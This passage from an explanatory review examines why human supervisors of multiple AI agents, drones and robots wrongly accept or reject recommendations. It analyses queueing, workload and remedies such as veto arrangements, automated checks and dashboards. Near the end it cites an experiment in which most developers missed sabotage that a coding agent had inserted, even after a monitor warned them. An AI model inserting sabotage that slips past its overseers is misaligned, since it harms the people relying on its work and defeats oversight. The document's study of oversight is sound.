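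The argument combines two different causes of error, load and lost skill. Too many prompts and too much text are forms of load, and a supervisor with fewer agents would have less of both. Lost skill persists after the load is gone. A developer who has approved an agent's code unread for a year may no longer know the project well enough to recognise an unusual but correct plan, and may wrongly reject it even with plenty of time to review it. Overwork may still have started that decline in skill.

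One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. This makes adaptation harder, but not impossible. Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have stopped checking individual actions and started watching for signs of trouble instead, but it is unclear whether this catches more mistakes.

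Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and activity logs would help, but disagree with the further objection that these would solve the problem. They point out that people need attention to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The experiments by Loft's group partly support them, because fuller explanations mainly helped people accept good advice and did little to help them refuse bad advice.

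### Analysts who followed a coin toss

People can also defer heavily to an agent when they supervise only one. Experts who delegate work to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 specialists in causal analysis spend about an hour with Claude Code. The task was to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to continue it.

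The analysis required four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin toss determined which option each participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

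Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on small choices in the analysis.

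Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not wrongful acceptance. It could even be reasonable for someone with no preference to choose the method that had an honest argument in its favour. The combined effect is more worrying, because in an exploratory analysis by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four methods alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

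The analysts deferred to the agent even though they did not have a queue of agents to supervise. The experiment did not vary time pressure, so an unhurried group might have deferred less. But forming an independent view may matter more than having time. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who discounted the AI's estimates, had read each X-ray themselves. The analysts had an agent that did much of the work, and may often have had no view of their own to compare with its advice. A developer who approves an agent's plan for unfamiliar code is in a similar position, even with nothing else to do.

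## Staffing, pacing and other remedies

An organisation can relieve an overworked supervisor by giving them fewer agents, slowing the requests, telling them what to look at next, or letting software answer some requests. These remedies save time or effort, but some reduce wrongful rejection only by letting more bad recommendations through. Most of the experiments measured workload, speed or mission results instead of wrong answers, so it is often uncertain how much a remedy improves judgement.

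### Fewer agents per person

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building with an unknown layout. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Operators collected the most objects with about six robots, but they lost more robots as the team grew, and they scored best with between four and six.

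Operators did worse with eight robots than with six, even though they could have left two outside. Only three people did this. Most sent too many robots in and then spent the last minute calling some of them back before they had collected anything. Supervisors may therefore not reduce their own load even when they are free to, and someone else may have to set the limit. The score does not show whether people with eight robots made worse judgements or only made fewer of them.

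The best number of agents per supervisor depends on the work. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even experienced operators had difficulty with three drones in complex settings.

The number of vehicles per person can also be a poor guide to workload when the rate of requests varies. Suppose one remote assistant covers 40 driverless cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and an answer takes 30 seconds. The assistant is busy 17% of the time. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the same 40 cars need 200% of the assistant's time. A company that staffs for the average day will have far too few assistants during the power cut, but if it hires enough for the power cut, they will be bored on most days. Having people who do other work but can start answering requests within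 minutes would reduce both problems.

### A shared queue

Two supervisors can also divide the same agents between them in different ways. Suppose 12 agents each send a request every 600 seconds on average, and an answer takes 80 seconds. If each supervisor looks after six agents, both have a utilisation of 80% and the mean wait is 320 seconds, as in the single-operator queue described earlier. One supervisor will sometimes have nothing to do while the other has a backlog.

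In a shared queue, whoever is free takes the request that has waited longest. For two supervisors, the mean wait is then

W = S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where S is again the mean answer time and ρ the utilisation. Here it is 80 × 0.64 / 0.36 = 142 seconds. Sharing cuts the wait by more than half, although both supervisors are as busy as before.

However, a supervisor who takes requests from all 12 agents will know less about each one and may need extra time to find out what it has been doing. The table shows what happens if this adds ten seconds to every answer.

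| Arrangement | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting over 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors, six agents each | 80% | 320 s | 38% |
| Two supervisors, shared queue | 80% | 142 s | 16% |
| Two supervisors, shared queue, 10 s longer per answer | 90% | 384 s | 44% |
| Three supervisors, four agents each | 53% | 91 s | 9% |
| Three supervisors, shared queue, 10 s longer per answer | 60% | 27 s | under 1% |

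With two supervisors, the shared queue loses its advantage if answers take about 8.5 seconds longer. With three, it is still much better when answers take ten seconds longer, because the supervisors have enough spare time to absorb the delay. Sharing a queue is therefore a poor substitute for hiring when everyone is already busy, but it makes good use of an extra supervisor.

These figures cover only delay. A supervisor who missed an agent's earlier requests may reject a good plan because they don't know the reason for it, or accept a bad one because they never heard the objection. Cummings and Mekdeci (2013), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, ask whether a team of operators achieves as much as the sum of its members' efforts. Lost context is one reason it might not. One compromise would be to give each supervisor their own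 agents and let a colleague step in only when a request has waited, say, two minutes.

### Prompting the operator less often

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested the OPS-USERS prompts at the 30-, 45- and 120-second intervals described earlier. They found that rapid replanning could cause high workload, and that the vehicles then performed worse as a team.

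Operators could also open the comparison screen without a prompt, or ignore a prompt. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) calls the operators who worked well with the planner "Consenters". They performed better and had a lower workload than the other operators. But agreeing to look at a schedule did not mean accepting it, so the Consenters may have rejected as many good schedules as the others did. Their cooperation also may not have caused their better results, because people with video game experience tended to cooperate more and may simply have been better at the task.

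At least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals, so the researchers let people choose their own. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 operators a dial with settings from 1 to 360 seconds and the option of turning the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions that started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

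Operators used the dial in 62% of the sessions but tended to stay near the initial setting. The median of their average intervals was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 seconds when they started at 45, and 93 seconds when they started at 120. They changed the 120-second setting most often, and on average shortened it. Clare and colleagues suggest people may have been too bored to wait two minutes.

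The fixed intervals in the earlier experiment affected utilisation, but the initial interval on the dial did not. Operators still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, although they were no busier and opened the comparison screen about as often as at the other settings. Overwork, as measured by utilisation, therefore can't explain the difference. The alerts may have hurt performance by breaking operators' concentration on other tasks, which utilisation doesn't measure.

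The dial did not improve performance overall. The best pace may also depend on the mission. Maere, Clare and Cummings report in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track targets less well. The published results of these experiments cover workload and mission performance but not how often people rejected a good schedule, so they don't show whether slower prompts reduce wrongful rejection.

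A planner could also interrupt the operator only when a new schedule is likely to make a significant difference. *Trade-offs Between Communication, Rescheduling, and Success Rate* proposes three algorithms that decide when to reschedule a team of agents, and finds that they can reschedule less often without a proportional drop in success rate. The algorithms were meant to save computing power and communication, but the same approach could reduce the demands on an operator's attention.

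In OPS-USERS, designers could do this by raising the margin by which a new schedule has to beat the current one. Suppose 30 schedules an hour beat the current one by at least 5%, but only 10 beat it by at least 10%. With the higher margin, the operator has three times as long to consider each schedule. But the operator never sees the other 20, and if some of them would have helped, the effect on the mission is the same as if the operator had rejected them. The log would contain fewer wrongful rejections partly because the planner offered fewer good schedules.

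### Letting operators set the planner's goals

Some operators reject schedules because their priorities differ from the planner's, and less frequent prompts won't change that. About 35% of the participants in the experiment by Cummings, Clare and Hart were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". If the operator's priorities are right, rejecting the planner's schedules may be correct.

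Clare therefore tested versions of the planner that let operators change its goals during a mission. In one version they could choose only one goal at a time, and in another they could combine several with equal weight. Across the 30 participants, neither version differed significantly from fixed goals in overall mission performance or workload. When operators could combine goals, they understood the situation better and had more spare mental capacity. When they could choose only one, they did better on individual goals such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke mission rules, for example by destroying a target without permission. An operator who sets the wrong goal will get schedules that serve that goal well, and may accept them for that reason.

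### Choosing what the supervisor looks at next

Software can recommend which agent a supervisor should attend to first. Crandall and colleagues used data from their first experiment to simulate many orders of work and find the best one. With eight robots, for example, the software gave low priority to sending more robots into the building during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that operators who followed the recommended order would score almost three points higher.

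Another 12 people then directed eight robots in three ways. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the software's suggestions highlighted, or pressed a button and let the software choose. Average scores did not differ significantly among the three.

One reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with a robot when the software chose it than when they chose it themselves. They had to work out what the robot was doing, whereas someone who picks a robot usually knows why they picked it. The simulation had assumed that people would take the same time in both cases.

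The original predictions no longer held after the researchers upgraded the computer between experiments. The upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such software should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Their experiment measured scores and interaction times, not whether people accepted or rejected correct recommendations.

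### Deciding how long to look

Software can also advise supervisors how long to spend on each request. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) bases this advice on the diffusion model of decisions. A longer look makes a correct answer more likely, but other requests lose value while they wait. The recommended time best balances accuracy against that loss.

In a simplified example, a correct answer is worth 100 points, and every request in the queue, including the current one, loses 0.1 points per second. The supervisor starts with no leaning, and the chance of a correct answer after t seconds is Φ(0.2√t), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If n requests are in the queue, and no more arrive, the supervisor should choose t to maximise

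100 × Φ(0.2√t) − 0.1 × n × t

With one request in the queue, the best time to spend on it is about 76 seconds, and the supervisor is right 96% of the time. With five, the best time is about 24 seconds per request, and the supervisor is right 84% of the time. A supervisor who speeds up in this way will make more mistakes on individual requests but lose less value across the whole queue.

These mistakes are equally likely with correct and wrong recommendations only because the supervisor starts with no leaning towards accepting or rejecting. With less time to decide, a supervisor who expects most recommendations to be correct will mainly err by accepting wrong ones, and one who expects bad advice will mainly err by rejecting correct ones.

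When a supervisor already leans strongly toward one answer, accuracy may improve very little in the first few seconds. A quick look then uses up time without changing the answer, and it can be better to skip the request and leave the outcome to the system's default. The method also depends on knowing how quickly a supervisor's accuracy improves with time. That rate probably differs between people and between kinds of request, and it could change as easily as the search times did in the robot experiment.

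### An adviser for the drone operator

Barr and colleagues built an agent that recommends specific actions, such as changing a drone's altitude, to a person supervising drones in a search and rescue mission. The operator can ignore the advice. Training the agent requires examples of people doing the job, which are expensive to collect, so the researchers recorded a few people and used software to generate many variations of what they did. A machine learning model trained on this data predicts the long-term results of each possible action. In tests with people, the agent significantly improved performance compared with baseline conditions.

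Better performance does not show which errors became rarer. Operators may have acted on more good advice, or the agent may have alerted them to problems they would otherwise have missed.

An advising agent also adds messages for the operator to read. In a preliminary test, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to deal with the many drone alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put all the messages in one tab and gave the two kinds different colours.

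The drones' alerts are an example of sorting requests by urgency. When a drone is very confident that it has seen a person, it stops and waits for the operator. When it is less confident, it sends an alert that expires, keeps searching around the spot, and dismisses the sighting unless its confidence rises. This lets the operator safely ignore more alerts, but if a doubtful sighting was a real person, an expired alert may mean that nobody goes to help. By setting both confidence levels, the operator decides how many real sightings to risk losing in exchange for fewer alerts.

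### Taking over a task when the supervisor falls behind

Adaptive automation takes over part of the work when the supervisor seems to need help. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports an experiment in which 16 people each supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each target the drone found. They also had to get the ground vehicle moving again when it stopped, respond to radio messages, and press a key if they noticed that a map icon had moved.

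Halfway through the mission, software always took over identifying targets in one condition and never did in another. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements up to then.

| | Software never took over | Software always took over | Software took over if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 23% | 43% | 58% |
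| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People clearly noticed more when they no longer had to identify targets, but it is less clear that the adaptive rule helped. The software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions (four per person), so people nearly always got the same help at the same moment as in the condition where it always took over. The adaptive condition still had significantly better results for icon movements and workload, but adapting to the individual can hardly explain this. The experiment is much stronger evidence for taking work off people than for waiting to do so until they fall behind.

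Parasuraman and colleagues measured attention, speed and workload, not errors in accepting or rejecting recommendations. When software takes over a task, the supervisor can no longer wrongly reject its correct answers, but its wrong answers may take effect without anyone checking them. The trigger has a similar limitation, because how reliably someone notices moving icons may not reflect how well they are judging targets.

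### Veto in place of consent

A veto arrangement lets the supervisor respond only to recommendations that look wrong, although it doesn't reduce the total number. In the earlier example of one operator with seven agents, 27 correct recommendations expired in every 200 requests. Under a veto arrangement, those 27 would go ahead, but so would three bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the bad ones do.

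Supervisors may also change how carefully they check. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* with 41 people, who each supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions. The participants had to classify soldiers in the drones' photographs as friendly, enemy or neutral, and choose a route without enemies for a convoy.

In the manual condition, participants chose every label themselves. In the advice condition, a drone suggested a label, but the participant still had to select it. In the consent condition, the label was already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" condition, the drones filed their labels immediately, and participants could correct them afterwards. This gave participants less control than a veto with a time limit would, because the label took effect before they could object.

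| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Going from advice to consent reduced workload by almost seven points, although participants had the same judgement to make. Much of the reduction probably came from not having to pick the label from a menu. Going from consent to veto reduced workload by another 1.5 points, which was not a significant difference.

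However, wrongful acceptance was most common in the veto condition, where participants left the largest share of the drones' mistakes uncorrected. The drones mislabelled only two of the 24 targets in each mission, so these errors could change a participant's accuracy by only about eight percentage points and are hard to see in the overall accuracy figures. Rebensky and colleagues did not report how often participants changed a correct label to a wrong one, so the experiment does not show whether veto reduced wrongful rejection.

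Preselected answers carry a similar risk because they make it quicker to accept a recommendation than to reject it, which gives a hurried person a reason to accept. For the same reason, they could help a supervisor who now cancels good schedules just to clear the screen.

### Grouping requests and checking them automatically

If an agent sends its requests together, the supervisor has to recall what the agent is doing only once. Suppose recalling this takes 10 seconds and each judgement takes 70. Three requests then take 220 seconds as a group, compared with 240 separately. Grouping is unsuitable for urgent decisions because the first request has to wait for the others.

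The saving is much larger if the supervisor gives one answer to the whole group, but so are the errors. If each recommendation is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, a group of ten contains at least one bad recommendation 65% of the time. Accepting such a group lets every bad one through, and rejecting it usually throws away eight or nine good ones. A screen that lets supervisors remove single items and accept the rest would avoid this choice, but only if they read the items.

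Automated checks reduce the number of requests a supervisor must review, without requiring the supervisor to treat them all alike. One such check, Anthropic's classifier, caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A check that approves routine requests can also leave the supervisor with a higher share of incorrect ones. Suppose agents send 200 requests, of which 180 (90%) are correct. Software approves 150 of them, including two incorrect ones, and passes the other 50 to the supervisor. Only 32 of those 50 (64%) are correct.

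The supervisor should now be more willing to reject. One example in the signal detection model is an ideal judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12 for whom both errors are equally harmful.

| | All 200 requests go to the supervisor | Software approves 150 first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct recommendations the supervisor rejects | 2% | 9% |
| Wrongful rejections | about 3 | about 3 |
| Wrongful acceptances by the supervisor | about 10 | about 4 |
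| Wrongful acceptances by the software | none | 2 |

The supervisor's rate of wrongful rejection rises more than fourfold, although the number of wrongful rejections stays about the same and the total number of errors falls. Someone who looked only at the rate might conclude that the supervisor had become worse or more overworked. The example assumes that the supervisor can judge the remaining requests as well as before. In practice, the software would probably leave the hardest requests to the supervisor, so the benefit would be smaller.

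Which work people give up also matters. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved a drone planner's results by up to 50%, but brought no significant improvement on tasks that required rapid, precise calculation. Removing requests for help with those calculations should save supervisors time with little effect on results, while removing other requests could save just as much time but lose the benefit of having a supervisor.

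### Making several agents easier to follow

People who supervise coding agents often lose time finding out which agent is doing what. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four sessions at once. Some had failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and some had lost track of which session was working on which feature.

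The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool with three parts. A planning screen helps the developer divide the work and shows which tasks depend on others. A logger records what each agent has done. A dashboard shows the state of every session and highlights those that need attention. ParallelPilot works alongside the developer's usual coding tools.

Sixteen developers did comparable sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent. They reported that they switched contexts less and that keeping track of agents took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

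The tool did not significantly improve developers' sense of control, or how successful they felt when they redirected an agent. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to monitor does not by itself make it easier to verify. A dashboard can show that an agent has finished, but the developer still has to read the code to check whether it is right. The researchers recommend that such tools let people move quickly from the overview to the underlying evidence. The main results cover speed and the developers' own impressions, not how often they answered requests wrongly.

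Clearer warnings may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% wrongly accepted the malicious code. Some of the developers said they hadn't dwelt on the warnings.

A better dashboard can also lead people to take on more work. For one supervisor with six agents, a dashboard that saves ten seconds per answer would cut the mean wait from 320 to 163 seconds. If the supervisor then added a seventh agent, the wait would rise to 312 seconds. The supervisor would get more done but would again feel pressure to hurry.

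### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy can help only if it addresses the cause of the error. The table also lists the new errors each remedy may introduce.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Were wrong answers measured? | Error it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents per person | Overwork | No, mission score | Lapses of attention from boredom |
| Shared queue | Long waits and lapses | No, calculated waits only | Either error, through lost context |
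| Less frequent prompts | Interruptions and overwork | No, workload and mission results | Good plans that never appear |
| Software that picks the next agent | Poor use of time | No, mission score and speed | Either error, through lost context |
| Adaptive automation | Overwork | No, attention, speed and workload | Wrongful acceptance |
| Veto in place of consent | Good actions blocked by lapses | Yes, wrongful acceptance only | Wrongful acceptance |
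| Dashboard for several agents | Lost context | No, speed and impressions | Either error, if people add more agents |
| Fuller explanations | Errors in combining evidence | Yes, both errors | Wrongful acceptance, if people agree too readily |

The two operators who cancelled the same good schedule needed different remedies. The hurried one needed someone else to handle the weapon launch, or a planner that held back its prompt until the launch was over. A fuller explanation would have done little for someone who looked at the screen for two seconds. The unhurried operator, who trusted a doubtful radar return, would probably have cancelled the schedule even while supervising half as many vehicles. That operator needed a display that showed how unreliable the radar was and whether the planner had already taken it into account.

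When both problems occur together, reducing the load first makes sense, because explanations take time to read, and in the experiment by Tatasciore and Loft they did not cancel the effect of a short deadline. If supervisors still reject good recommendations once they have time to examine them, the organisation can improve how the system presents its evidence. Starting with a veto or automatic approval instead may remove wrongful rejections from the log before anyone has found out what caused them.
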